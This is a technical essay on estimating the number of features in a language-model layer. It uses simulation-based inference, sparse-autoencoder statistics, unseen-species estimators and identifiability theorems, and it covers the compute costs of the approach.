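The firing frequencies of latents should reflect the power-law exponent $\alpha$. Only the shape of the distribution is informative, because the frequencies add up to the SAE's L0, which the user chooses. Michaud and colleagues measured the slope between the 100th and 10,000th most frequent latents in two SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection. It was −0.74 in an SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with about 32,000. If each latent were a feature, $\alpha$ would be 0.74 or 0.57.

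They infer that the error curve should have an exponent of about −0.5 to −0.7. But their formula requires subtracting 1 from $\alpha$ first, which leaves a negative number. These slopes belong to the case $\alpha<1$, in which the curve isn't a simple power law and does depend on $N$.

A slope also doesn't fully describe the distribution. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithms of the frequencies were approximately normal, so several quantiles would make a better statistic. They also found that the most frequent latents in GPT-2 small tracked the position in the text, and that two of these fired on roughly 40% and 35% of tokens. The simulator has no positions, so removing such latents from the comparison might be best. No summary will contain much information about rare features if the SAE learns only the frequent ones.

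Co-firing is the most direct evidence about correlation and hierarchy. For two latents $a$ and $b$, one can compute

$$\frac{P(a\text{ and }b\text{ fire})}{P(a\text{ fires})\,P(b\text{ fires})},$$

which is 1 if they fire independently. Correlated features should spread these ratios out above and below 1. In the simulator's trees, mutually exclusive siblings should have a ratio of 0, and a child should never fire without its parent.

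SAEs distort this pattern in several ways. A latent for "dog" may stay off when a latent for "golden retriever" fires, because the "golden retriever" direction already includes the "dog" direction. This effect, called absorption, can make a parent and child look mutually exclusive. An SAE with too few latents may also merge correlated features into one latent, which hides their co-firing. In a TopK SAE, only a fixed number of latents can fire at once, which slightly lowers all the ratios. The same distortions should occur on simulated activations, so they don't rule the statistic out, but they could make strong correlation and hierarchy hard to distinguish.

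### Decoder directions

The cosine between each latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbour resembles $\rho_{\rm mm}$, and should increase with the clustering parameter $\kappa$. Michaud and colleagues found that these cosines were substantially higher in Gemma Scope SAEs than they would be for random directions. This could be because the model's features cluster, or because several latents represent parts of one feature.

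Training artefacts contribute too. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined, those neighbours were all dead. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) found about 357 duplicate latents with a standard ReLU design and 26 with BatchTopK, in SAEs with 6,144 latents trained on GPT-2 small. The two also differed in how many latents were active.

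The decoder directions may also depend heavily on where they started. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs on real activations while keeping each decoder direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These SAEs explained only about 6% less variance than unrestricted ones. If ordinary training also leaves many directions near their starting points, their cosines will partly reflect the random initialisation, and the effect of $\kappa$ will be harder to see.

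### Agreement between SAEs

Agreement between SAEs trained with different random seeds is a natural substitute for feature recovery, which nobody can measure on a real layer. Two SAEs that have both found the true features should agree, whereas two that have failed can fail in different ways. Agreement should fall when the layer has many more features than the SAE can learn.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds fell as they added latents or allowed more of them to be active, and rose with longer training. Agreement was also higher for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on the sum of the latents' activations than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that SAEs trained from different seeds shared over 90% of their latents, but those SAEs were smaller and had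 a different design.

The effect of training length is large. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts a latent as matched if the other SAE has a direction with an absolute cosine above 0.9:

| Latents | Training data | Latents matched between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 200 million activations | 19.8% |
| 2,048 | 101 million activations | 30.7% |
| 16,384 | 12,288 activations, reused many times | 0.004% |
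| 2,048 | 12,288 activations, reused many times | 0.34% |

If a simulation trained its SAEs on too little data, their agreement would be low for reasons unrelated to $N$. Agreement also depends on the initial weights. Two SAEs with the same initial weights but differently ordered data still matched on 30% of their latents at the end of training. Their agreement had fallen during training, while agreement between SAEs with different seeds rose.

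Comparing individual latents may be too strict. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) analysed 96 seeds and found that unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but the subspaces they spanned did. The SAEs seem to find the same regions of activation space and divide them differently. The overlap between subspaces could be a second, less noisy statistic, though it would reflect the covariance of the activations more than the number of features.

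### Dead latents

The number of dead latents seems to offer a simple way to estimate $N$: one could widen the SAE until latents start to die, and take its number of latents at that point as the estimate. In Conjecture's artificial data, latents almost never died while the SAE had no more latents than there were features, and began to die when it had more or when the sparsity penalty was too high.

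This doesn't work on real layers because latents die mostly for other reasons. In *Beyond SAEs*, a ReLU design with about 32 active latents had 6 dead latents when trained with 3,072 latents and 845 when trained with 6,144. Counting the live latents in the larger SAE would give about 5,300 features in that layer of GPT-2 small. But a BatchTopK SAE with 6,144 latents, 64 of them active, had no dead latents. Gao and colleagues had up to 90% dead latents in some experiments, but two changes to the training method kept the share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents.

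The number of dead latents also depends on SAE design in SynthSAEBench, which uses artificial data. BatchTopK SAEs had more dead latents when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed only 15 active latents, while matching-pursuit SAEs never had any. Many of the latents counted as dead did fire, but too rarely for the test to detect. The count also varies a lot between runs. *Beyond SAEs* reports 845 dead latents with a standard deviation of 365. The number of dead latents is probably the least useful of the six statistics.

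### Comparisons with real layers

The closest precedent for this procedure is Conjecture's December 2022 report, in which the plots for artificial data and for a small language model didn't match. On the artificial data, a smaller and a larger SAE agreed most when the smaller one had as many latents as there were features. On the language model, SAEs of different sizes often learned quite different directions, and their agreement had no clear peak.

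Many of the possible reasons the report lists resemble missing simulator settings. They include too few features per dimension, the wrong firing probabilities or correlations, background noise, and features whose directions vary from one input to the next. The report also lists the possibility that the SAEs may have been too small or not fully trained.

In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge followed up with *Minor sparse coding update*. They raised the number of features in the artificial data from two per dimension to eight, for a total of 512, and replaced exponentially decaying firing probabilities with a power law. They also switched to a tiny language model, whose layer had only 64 dimensions. The plots for the artificial data and the language model now looked much more alike, and they very tentatively estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features.

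This is indirect inference by eye, and it shows why the method needs more than one simulated setting. They changed several things at once, so the match doesn't show which change mattered, though they mainly attributed the earlier mismatch to undertrained SAEs. The match also doesn't show that artificial data with 300 or 3,000 features would have matched less well.

A match could also occur for the wrong reasons. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that measures of SAE quality were broadly similar for trained and untrained networks. A sensible control would be to run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network and check whether $\theta$ differs.

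Engels and colleagues used linear regression to predict an SAE's error from the original activation. How the predicted and unpredicted parts of the error change with the SAE's width could serve as another statistic. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, the unpredicted part stayed about the same size as SAEs grew wider, when the number of active latents was fixed. Their explanation is that features the SAE hasn't learned are linearly predictable, and that wider SAEs leave fewer features unlearned.

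They then tried to reproduce this with artificial activations. When they built the activations from a trained SAE's latents and removed some latents to imitate a narrower SAE, the unpredictable part again stayed constant. When they instead used 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with power-law weights and an L0 of about 100, the unpredictable part rose and fell as they removed features. They suspect that random directions lack some of the structure of the SAE's directions. The simplest version of the simulator also uses random directions, so repeating this test with clustering, correlations and trees switched on would be an easy way to find out whether those settings supply the missing structure.

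## Which parameters the data can and cannot tell apart

Two settings of the simulator can be hard to tell apart for two reasons, and both affect the feature count. The first is that the settings may produce exactly the same distribution of activations. For example, a single signed feature produces the same distribution as two opposite features that share one number. The parameter that differs between the settings is then not identifiable, and only an assumption can settle it, however much data there is. The second is that the distributions may differ so little that detecting the difference would take an impractical number of inputs. More data or a better statistic can help in that case.

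### Rare features

Two hypothetical layers of width 768 each have 1,000 common features that fire on 3% of inputs. The first also has a million rare features that each fire on four inputs in a million. The second has ten million rare features that each fire a tenth as often. All features have strength 1, fire independently and point in random directions.

| | One million rare features | Ten million rare features |
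|---|---|---|
| Feature count $N$ | 1,001,000 | 10,001,000 |
| L0 | 34 | 34 |
| $N_{\rm eff}$ from squared firing probabilities | 1,284 | 1,284 |
| $N_{\rm eff}$ from entropy | 3,238 | 4,245 |
| Excess kurtosis along random directions | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| Average cubed dot product | 0.748 | 0.748 |

The rare features add 4 to L0 in both layers. They hardly affect the first effective count, $34^2/\sum_i p_i^2$, because the squares of their firing probabilities sum to at most 0.000016, compared with 0.9 for the common features. The entropy-based count changes, but calculating it would require an SAE that had found millions of rare features.

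The average cubed dot product, which depends most directly on $N$, differs by about 0.000014 between the layers. Recording more inputs wouldn't reveal this difference, because chance overlaps among the 1,000 common features shift the average up or down by about 0.0002. That shift depends on the features' directions, so it stays the same however many inputs one records. To remove it, one would have to find those directions first.

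The two layers would be easy to tell apart if we could see which features fired on each input. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have yet to catch. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) describes a naturalist who spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. A formula by Good and Toulmin predicts how many new species he would find in another two years: $118-74+44-\dots=75$. In one of the paper's sampling models, each sample is a set of species, and each species appears in it independently with its own probability, as features do in the simulator.

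A related formula estimates the total number of species, including those not yet seen. If $n_1$ species have appeared once and $n_2$ twice, then about $n_1^2/(2n_2)$ haven't appeared at all, provided that the missing ones are equally common. In 100,000 inputs from the first layer, about 268,000 features would fire once and 54,000 twice, so the formula correctly estimates 670,000 unseen features. In the second layer, about 384,000 would fire once and 7,700 twice, and the formula correctly estimates 9.6 million unseen features.

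Now suppose the first layer also has 100 million features that each fire once in a trillion inputs. $N$ is then about a hundred times larger, but in 100,000 inputs the extra features fire only about ten times in total, so the estimate hardly changes. If the missing features vary in how often they fire, the formula gives only a lower bound.

A better formula can't fix this. *Estimating the number of classes* (Mao and Lindsay, 2007) proves that the number of species is identifiable in its model, but that two populations with very different numbers of species can produce almost identical data. If a method always gives a confidence interval with a finite upper end, there are populations for which the interval almost never contains the true number. An upper limit that has the stated coverage is therefore often infinite, though lower limits don't have this problem.

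In one of Mao and Lindsay's examples, researchers had found 1,825 different genes in 2,586 sequenced fragments. From these data, two existing estimators gave totals of about 4,100 and 10,000 genes, and a third gave a negative number.

One could estimate how many new features would appear in more text, rather than the total number of features. Orlitsky and colleagues showed that one can predict how many new species will appear in further samples, but only up to roughly $\ln n$ times as many samples as the $n$ already collected. For 10 million inputs, $\ln n$ is about 16, so the predictions could cover 16 times as much text, up to a constant factor.

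The other way is to assume that no feature is rarer than some limit. *Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen* (Wu and Yang, 2015) covers populations in which every species makes up at least one in $k$ individuals. Estimating the number of species then takes about $k/\ln k$ observations, times a factor that depends on the desired accuracy. In the second layer, each rare feature accounts for one firing in 85 million, so one would need on the order of 5 million firings, or 140,000 inputs.

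Features also fire together, which most of these models rule out. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) allows for dependence between species and splits the error of the Good–Toulmin formula into a part due to individual frequencies and a part due to dependence. For predictions up to a doubling of the sample, the formula's worst-case error is at most twice the lowest possible.

All these results assume that the observer can see and recognise each firing. In a layer, the observer sees only the sum of the active features, so the results are best cases for it.

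The proposed simulator avoids the problem by assuming that one power law covers both common and rare features. The firing probabilities must sum to L0, so L0 and the probabilities of the common features together determine $N$. Suppose L0 is 34 and the most common feature fires on 13.4% of inputs. If the exponent is 0.5, $N$ is 16,384. If it is 0.57 or 0.74, the slopes that Michaud and colleagues measured in two SAEs, $N$ is about 56,000 or 11 million. SBI could therefore return a fairly narrow posterior for $N$ that depends mostly on extrapolating the power law to features that hardly ever fired.

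### Overlap and feature count

Overlap is a poor guide to $N$ even for someone who knows it precisely. For random directions, $\rho_{\rm mm}$ is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N/D}$, so $N$ is roughly $e^{D\rho_{\rm mm}^2/2}$. A small error $\delta$ in $\rho_{\rm mm}$ therefore multiplies the estimate of $N$ by about

$$e^{D\,\rho_{\rm mm}\,\delta}.$$

In 768 dimensions, with a $\rho_{\rm mm}$ of 0.15, an error of 0.01 in $\rho_{\rm mm}$ changes the estimated number of features by a factor of about three. In 2,000 dimensions, with a $\rho_{\rm mm}$ of 0.14, the same error changes the estimate by a factor of 16. Because $\rho_{\rm mm}$ depends so weakly on the number of features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark can have about the same overlap as a wider layer with a billion features.

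SAEs make the problem worse because they find only some of the directions. Suppose an SAE with 4,096 latents has perfectly recovered 4,096 randomly directed features in a layer of width 768. The average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour would be about 0.14 whether the layer has 16,384 features or a billion, because the average depends on the number of latents, which the user chose.

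Clustering removes most of the remaining information about $N$. If features in the same tree have a cosine of 0.3 with each other, their nearest neighbours will nearly always be in that tree, so the typical overlap depends on $\kappa$ and tree size and hardly at all on $N$.

Unlimited data could resolve this confusion, at least in principle, because anyone who knew all the directions could simply count them.

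### What counts as one feature

Some parameter settings with different values of $N$ produce exactly the same activations. If two features always fire together, with strengths in a fixed ratio, their sum always points in the same direction, so they are equivalent to one feature with that direction.

Hierarchy leads to less obvious cases. Take the earlier directions for "animal", $(1, 0)$, "dog", $(0.6, 0.8)$, and "bird", $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose that all strengths are 1 and that every animal is either a dog or a bird. The same activations then have a second description, in which "dog" and "bird" each include the animal part:

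| | Animal, dog and bird | Only dog and bird |
|---|---|---|
| Feature count $N$ | 3 | 2 |
| Features active for one animal | 2 | 1 |
| Activation for a dog | $(1,0)+(0.6,0.8)=(1.6,0.8)$ | $1.79\times(0.89,0.45)=(1.6,0.8)$ |
| Activation for a bird | $(1,0)+(-0.6,0.8)=(0.4,0.8)$ | $0.89\times(0.45,0.89)=(0.4,0.8)$ |
| Overlap $\rho_{\rm mm}$ | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The two descriptions give the same activations for every input, so no statistic of the activations can tell them apart, even though they differ in feature count, L0, overlap, strengths and hierarchy.

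The benchmark's trees show the same effect on a larger scale. Each has a root and three levels below it, with 85 features in total. If all strengths were equal and every active parent had exactly one active child, each tree could be replaced with 64 mutually exclusive features, one for every path from the root to the lowest level. An active tree would then have an L0 of one instead of four. Paths that differ only in their last feature would have a cosine of about 0.75, because they share three of their four nearly perpendicular parts. A fitting procedure could therefore represent the hierarchy as strongly clustered features instead.

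Rewriting can also increase $N$. Ten independent features of constant strength are equivalent to 1,023 mutually exclusive features, one for each non-empty combination of the ten. In the extreme, every recorded activation could be its own feature that fires exactly once.

If the strengths of "animal" and "dog" vary independently, the data can distinguish the two features from a single combined one, because their sum covers part of a plane, which a single direction can't reproduce. Examples of animals that are neither dogs nor birds also help, because "animal" then needs a direction of its own. The benchmark has both kinds of evidence, but its strengths typically vary by only about 13% of their mean, and interference could easily hide variation that small.

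In SBI, the choice of simulator sets a convention for counting features but doesn't resolve the ambiguity. The proposed simulator lets features form trees and limits clustering to 0.5, so it can't represent the description with 64 exclusive features per tree. Its $N$ counts parents and children separately. A simulator with overlapping, exclusive features and no parents could fit the same data equally well and give a different $N$.

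### Weak features and Gaussian noise

By the central limit theorem, the sum of a large population of weak features can look like Gaussian noise.

The earlier example had 16,384 features of strength 1, with 34 active on average. Suppose we add a million features of strength 0.058, each active on one input in a thousand. Together, these weak features have a tenth of the variance of the original ones. Replacing them with Gaussian noise of the same covariance would change the excess kurtosis along random directions by about 0.000025 and the average cubed dot product by about 0.00000004. The original values of both statistics are about 0.07.

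Projecting onto a weak feature's own direction doesn't help much, because interference there has a standard deviation of about 0.22, nearly four times the feature's strength. Even if the direction were already known and the rest of the layer were exactly Gaussian, the feature would skew the projection only very slightly. It would take about 18 billion inputs to bring the sampling error in the skewness down to the size of the skewness itself.

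If the component really is Gaussian, it has a covariance, but no amount of data can determine how many features it contains or in which directions they point. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* explains that rotating a set of independent standard Gaussian sources in any way leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

In a real layer, the variance that SAEs leave unexplained could come from millions of weak features, from noise, or from both. A simulator that included both weak features and noise could reproduce this variance with either one, so the inferred split between them would depend largely on the prior.

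### What the uniqueness theorems guarantee

Under certain assumptions, the directions in an additive model are provably unique even when there are more features than dimensions, so $N > D$ doesn't by itself prevent us from identifying them.

#### Independent features

The first group of theorems comes from independent component analysis, which treats the data as a linear mixture of independent sources. Eriksson and Koivunen proved the central result in 2004, and *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) restates it. For any number of sources, if none is Gaussian, the directions are unique, apart from their order and scale, exactly when no two lie along the same line.

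Features that are off most of the time are not Gaussian, so the layers with a million and ten million rare features have different distributions and could be told apart with unlimited data. The condition about lines rules out opposite pairs, each of which would count as one source under the theorem.

Wang and Seigal showed that if two or more sources are Gaussian, not all the directions are unique. They also showed that with exactly one Gaussian source, directions in general position are all unique if there are at most $D(D-1)/2$ of them, which is 294,528 for a width of 768. Above that number, only the Gaussian source's direction becomes ambiguous. The directions of the non-Gaussian sources are unique in every case, so in theory Gaussian noise doesn't prevent anyone from counting features.

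Noise makes it harder to determine how those features behave. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* proves that the sources' distributions remain identifiable under Gaussian noise, but only when there are no more sources than dimensions. *Complex Random Vectors and ICA Models* distinguishes models in which only the directions are unique from models in which the distributions are unique too. This matters because SBI is used here to estimate firing probabilities and strengths as well as directions.

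The theorems also assume that the exact distribution of the data is known, which is far from true in practice. Wang and Seigal's method for finding the directions uses fourth-order cumulants, which extend the quantity behind kurtosis to many dimensions. According to results they cite, the exact fourth-order cumulants of a layer of width 768 would determine up to about 19 million directions in general position. But there are 14.6 billion of these cumulants, which would have to be estimated from samples, and a rare feature contributes almost nothing to any of them.

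#### Sparse features

Independence is a doubtful assumption for real features, and a second group of theorems replaces it with a limit on how many features can be active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which red, green and blue are three evenly spaced arrows in a plane. Dark red (red at strength 1/3) gives the same vector as salmon (red at 1, green and blue at 2/3). If at most two colours can be active, salmon is ruled out, so the vector must represent dark red.

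Here the directions are known, but Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, considered the harder case in which they are unknown. They assumed that at most $k$ features are active on any input, that there is no noise, and that different combinations of up to $k$ active features always give different vectors. Almost every set of directions meets the last condition if $D$ is at least $2k$. Under these assumptions, enough varied inputs and the correct $N$ determine the directions and strengths uniquely, apart from order and scale.

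One version of the theorem uses $k+1$ inputs for every possible set of $k$ features. With 16,384 features and $k=34$, that is more than $10^{106}$ inputs. Far fewer may also be enough, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a data set of realistic size.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended the theorem to noisy data and to dictionaries of the wrong size. Under their conditions, any dictionary that fits the data with the same $k$ has at least as many directions as the true one. The data give a lower bound on the number of directions but, as with unseen species, no upper bound. One has to assume an upper limit to rule out trivial solutions such as a separate direction for every input.

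Hierarchy violates one of their conditions. The allowed firing patterns that include a given feature must have no other feature in common. "Dog" fails this condition because every pattern that includes it also includes "animal". All non-root features in the benchmark's trees also fail, and these make up 10,752 of the 16,384 features. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but its failure is consistent with the example in which two features replaced three.

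#### Sparse autoencoders

Even if the directions are unique, an SAE may not find them. Shi and colleagues summarise three recent results. Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that an SAE variant recovers the features if the activations follow a particular generative model. Cui and colleagues (2025) derived formulas for the best possible SAE in certain settings and found that it recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. Tang and colleagues (2026) analysed the training objectives of SAEs and related methods and found that different solutions can be equally good. Their analysis also explains how training can produce dead latents and absorption.

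These results are a smaller problem for indirect inference than for direct counting, but no SAE can distinguish two parameter settings that produce the same distribution of activations.

### When the posterior repeats the prior

SBI returns a posterior for $N$ whether or not the data contain any information about it. Let $\phi$ stand for the quantities that do affect the data, such as L0 and the firing probabilities of common features. If the data depend on $\theta$ only through $\phi$, Bayes' rule gives

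$$p(N \mid \text{data}) = \int p(N \mid \phi)\; p(\phi \mid \text{data})\, d\phi.$$

The data update $\phi$, but for any given $\phi$ the distribution of $N$ is the same as before.

In practice, the data will probably rule out small values of $N$ and leave the large ones alone. Suppose they exclude fewer than 10,000 features and say nothing else. With a log-uniform prior, the upper limit then determines the result:

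| Upper limit of the prior | Posterior median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | 11,000 to 890,000 |
| 1 billion | 3.2 million | 13,000 to 750 million |

A paper that reported only the first row would seem to have measured $N$ to within about a factor of ten. Repeating the analysis with a different upper limit is an easy way to check this. If the median moves with the limit, the data provide only a lower bound.

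Comparing the posterior with the prior can also mislead in the other direction, because the posterior for $N$ can shift without any direct evidence of rare features. Suppose the data show that L0 is 50 and the power-law exponent is 0.75. The posterior then excludes any $N$ below about 32,000, because with fewer features the most common one would have to fire with a probability above one. This inference is valid if the power law holds for all features, but the data contain no independent evidence that it does. One could test how much the estimate depends on this assumption by giving rare features their own exponent, so that the common features no longer constrain $N$.

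### What to report instead

The data determine some quantities better than $N$. L0 and the version of $N_{\rm eff}$ based on squared firing probabilities are the same for the layer with a million rare features and the layer with ten million, so we can estimate them without knowing how many rare features there are. The entropy-based version differs between the two layers. All these quantities still depend on how we describe the data. L0 doubles if "animal" counts as a separate feature, and it would rise from 34 to over 1,000 if we counted the million weak features in the earlier example.

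A count of features above a stated firing rate is closer to what people mean by the number of features:

$$N(q) = \text{number of features with } p_i \ge q.$$

Both layers have 1,000 features at a firing-rate threshold of one in 10,000, so $N(1/10{,}000)$ is 1,000 for each. At a threshold of one in a million, the first layer has 1,001,000 features and the second still has 1,000, so any count must be reported with its threshold. The threshold provides the minimum firing rate that Wu and Yang's result requires, although their result also assumes that one can observe the firings. The definition should also include a minimum strength, because weak features can be mistaken for noise.

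A sensible threshold depends on the amount of data. In 10 million inputs, a feature with a firing rate of one in 100,000 fires about 100 times, but one with a rate of one in 100 million will probably not fire at all. Calculating $N(q)$ takes no extra simulation, since each draw from the posterior specifies all the firing probabilities. One could plot it for a range of thresholds under two or three priors on $N$. The curves should agree at high firing rates, and the point at which they separate shows how rare a feature can be before the prior largely determines the estimate.

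## Fitting the parameters: algorithms, cost and calibration

Plotting $N(q)$ requires draws from the posterior, and rejection ABC is the simplest way to get them. It becomes impractical with more than a few statistics, because a simulation has to match the real layer on all of them at once. Suppose one simulation in ten falls within the tolerance on any given statistic, and the statistics vary independently. Keeping 100 draws then takes about 10,000 simulations with two statistics and about ten billion with eight. Running ten billion simulations would take about a thousand years on one H100 at the speed measured for 16,384 features.

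Loosening the tolerance doesn't help much. With eight statistics, keeping one simulation in a hundred would require a tolerance on each statistic loose enough to admit 56% of simulations, so it would rule out very little. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) notes that all versions of ABC face this "curse of dimensionality", though some waste fewer simulations than others.

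### Sequential ABC and regression adjustment

Rejection ABC keeps drawing settings from the whole prior, even after it becomes clear that most of the prior doesn't fit. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) ABC gradually concentrates on the settings that do:

1. Draw settings from the prior and keep those that match within a loose tolerance.
2. Pick one of the kept settings at random, change it slightly, and simulate again.
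3. Keep the new setting if it matches within a tighter tolerance.
4. Repeat until there are enough new settings, then tighten the tolerance and start another round from them.

The new settings no longer come from the prior, so each needs a weight to correct for this:

$$w_i \propto \frac{p(\theta_i)}{\sum_j w_j^{\rm old}\, K(\theta_i \mid \theta_j^{\rm old})},$$

where $K$ is the probability density of moving from an old setting to the new one. The output is a weighted sample from the approximate posterior. The method involves no training, but it needs a new run for every layer one wants to study. It can also lose part of the posterior. If no setting with a very large $N$ survives an early round, later rounds are unlikely to find that region again.

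Regression adjustment corrects the kept draws for not matching exactly. It fits a linear regression of the parameters on the statistics among the kept draws, then moves each draw to where the regression predicts it would be if its statistics had matched:

$$\theta_i^{\rm adj} = \theta_i - \hat\beta^{\top}(s_i - s_{\rm obs}).$$

In the earlier toy run, the "real" layer had four features and a variance of 0.360. The kept draws had 4, 8 and 20 features, with variances of 0.360, 0.380 and 0.392. Regressing $\ln N$ on the variance gives a slope of about 48.7, and the adjusted counts are 4.0, 3.0 and 4.2. They are this close to four because the toy run used exact expectations. With noisy variances, the slope would be shallower and the adjusted counts would rightly stay more spread out. The adjustment can mislead when the tolerance is so wide that a straight line no longer describes how $\ln N$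 varies with the variance.

### Synthetic likelihood

Synthetic likelihood replaces the tolerance with an assumption that the statistics follow a multivariate normal distribution at any given setting. To evaluate a setting $\theta$, one runs the simulator $m$ times, calculates the mean $\hat\mu(\theta)$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma(\theta)$ of the statistics, and uses

$$p(s_{\rm obs}\mid\theta)\approx \mathcal{N}\big(s_{\rm obs};\ \hat\mu(\theta),\ \hat\Sigma(\theta)\big)$$

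as the likelihood. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits settings in proportion to their posterior probability, then produces the posterior sample.

The central limit theorem makes the assumption plausible for averages over many inputs. But chance overlaps between common features cause shifts that don't average out over inputs, and these shifts may not be normally distributed, so one would have to check.

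The larger problem is the amount of computation. Running 100 simulations at each of 10,000 settings would produce a million data sets. With a million activations in each, that would take about 930 GPU-hours for 16,384 features and 40,000 GPU-hours for a million features. Kelly and colleagues add that the number of simulations needed grows with the square of the number of statistics, unless one simplifies the covariance matrix.

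### Neural posterior estimation

Neural posterior estimation (NPE) uses every simulation, including those that look nothing like the real layer. One draws settings from the prior, simulates a data set at each, and trains a neural network on the resulting pairs of settings and statistics. The network takes the statistics $s$ as input and outputs a probability distribution $q_\phi(\theta\mid s)$. Training adjusts its weights $\phi$ to minimise

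$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=E\big[-\log q_\phi(\theta\mid s)\big],$$

where the average is over the simulated pairs. The loss is low when the network gives high probability to the settings that actually produced the statistics. For any given $s$, the lowest possible average is reached when $q_\phi$ equals the posterior, so no likelihood or tolerance is needed.

In the simplest version, the network outputs the mean and covariance of a normal distribution. A normalising flow is more flexible. It passes normally distributed numbers through a series of learned, invertible transformations and can represent posteriors that are skewed or have several peaks.

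After training, the network returns a posterior for new statistics in milliseconds. The same network could therefore analyse many layers, provided they all have the same width and are recorded on the same number of inputs.

The main weakness of NPE is that the network may not have learned the posterior accurately, especially if few simulations landed near the real statistics. Deistler and colleagues write that most successful applications of SBI used at least a few thousand simulations. Across 106 published applications, they found no significant correlation between the number of parameters and the number of simulations, so the fact that $\theta$ has eight entries is a poor guide to how many simulations this problem needs.

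### Why one activation isn't an observation

Neural likelihood estimation (NLE) trains a network that takes $\theta$ as input and outputs a distribution over the data. MCMC then turns this approximate likelihood into a posterior. NLE is efficient when the data consist of independent observations, because one can train the network on single observations and multiply their likelihoods, whereas NPE has to train on whole simulated data sets.

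That advantage disappears here because a layer's activations are independent only given the feature directions, which $\theta$ doesn't include. If the directions are random, a single centred activation is equally likely to point anywhere, so only its length carries information about $\theta$. Multiplying a million single-activation likelihoods would therefore lose the information in the covariance and the cubed dot products, which depend on how activations relate to one another. Both methods have to treat a whole data set as one observation, so each simulation yields just one training example.

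NLE could still learn the distribution of the summary statistics of whole data sets. It would then need about as many simulations as NPE, plus the MCMC step.

### Handling the feature count

$N$ is an integer that could lie anywhere from thousands to millions or more, so it makes sense to infer $\log_{10} N$ and treat it as continuous. On a linear scale, an error of 10,000 would count the same at $N=10{,}000$ as at a million. The simulator rounds $N$ to a whole number, which changes it by at most 0.05% because the prior's lower limit is 1,000.

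Changing $N$ also changes the number of hidden directions and firing variables. Methods that infer these variables would have to move between spaces of different dimensions. SBI methods avoid this because they only run the simulator.

Repeating the analysis with a lower upper limit on $N$ doesn't require a new run, only discarding the posterior draws above that limit. With a log-uniform prior, the remaining draws follow the posterior that the lower limit would have given, apart from approximation errors. Raising the limit does require new simulations, so it makes sense to start with the widest prior that the available compute allows.

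### Choosing or learning the statistics

ABC works best with a few informative statistics. *Constructing Summary Statistics for Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Fearnhead and Prangle, 2010) showed that the best statistics for estimating the parameters as accurately as possible are the parameters' posterior means. These are unknown, but one can estimate them by running an extra round of simulations and regressing the parameters on a larger set of candidate statistics. The regression's predictions then serve as the statistics for ABC, with one per parameter regardless of the number of candidates.

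For $N$, the regression would have a good starting point, because the earlier formulas for independent features combine to give

$$\log N = \log(\text{kurtosis}) - \log(\text{scaled cubed dot product}) + \text{constant}.$$

A linear regression of $\log N$ on the logarithms of the statistics should give weights close to $+1$ and $-1$, adjusted for the effects of correlation and hierarchy.

NPE can learn its statistics at the same time as the posterior by using an embedding network to compress the raw data. In one of Deistler and colleagues' examples, such a network compressed two simulated gravitational-wave signals of 8,192 numbers each. After training on 75,000 simulations, NPE inferred the masses of two black holes from the compressed signals.

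A million activations of width 768 contain 768 million numbers, so an embedding network would have to work on a small sample of the activations. The order of the inputs carries no information in the simulator, and set transformers are embedding networks that ignore order. Rotating all the activations together should make no difference either, and one could enforce this by giving the network the dot products between activations instead of the activations.

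Large embedding networks need many simulations, which are also hard to store. Ten thousand sets of a million activations would occupy about 31 terabytes at four bytes per number. Calculating a few dozen statistics during each simulation and discarding the activations would be more practical. Deistler and colleagues note that choosing statistics by hand also lets one restrict the comparison to properties that the simulator is expected to reproduce.

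### The compute budget

The compute needed for 10,000 simulations depends mostly on whether the statistics require training SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that training one SAE on their benchmark takes 15–20 minutes on an H100.

| For 10,000 simulations | 16,384 features | 1 million features |
|---|---|---|
| Generate one million activations each | 9 GPU-hours | 400 GPU-hours |
| Train one SAE each, on 200 million activations | 2,500–3,300 GPU-hours | At least 79,000 GPU-hours |

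The last figure is so high because SAE training uses 200 times as many activations. With a million features, generating the activations takes about eight hours per SAE, before training starts. Using several widths or seeds would increase the training compute further.

A real run would draw $N$ from the prior instead of fixing it. Simulating 10,000 draws from the log-uniform prior between 1,000 and a million would take about 60 GPU-hours, based on interpolation between the measured speeds. The third of the draws with more than 100,000 features would account for about 85% of that time.

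Direct statistics are therefore the obvious choice for the main run. They add little computing time, since an H100 can compute a covariance matrix or a few billion dot products in a few seconds at most. They may also need fewer than a million activations. By the earlier estimate, about 90,000 are enough to measure the cubed dot product to within 10% for a million features, and using 100,000 per simulation would cut the 60 hours to six.

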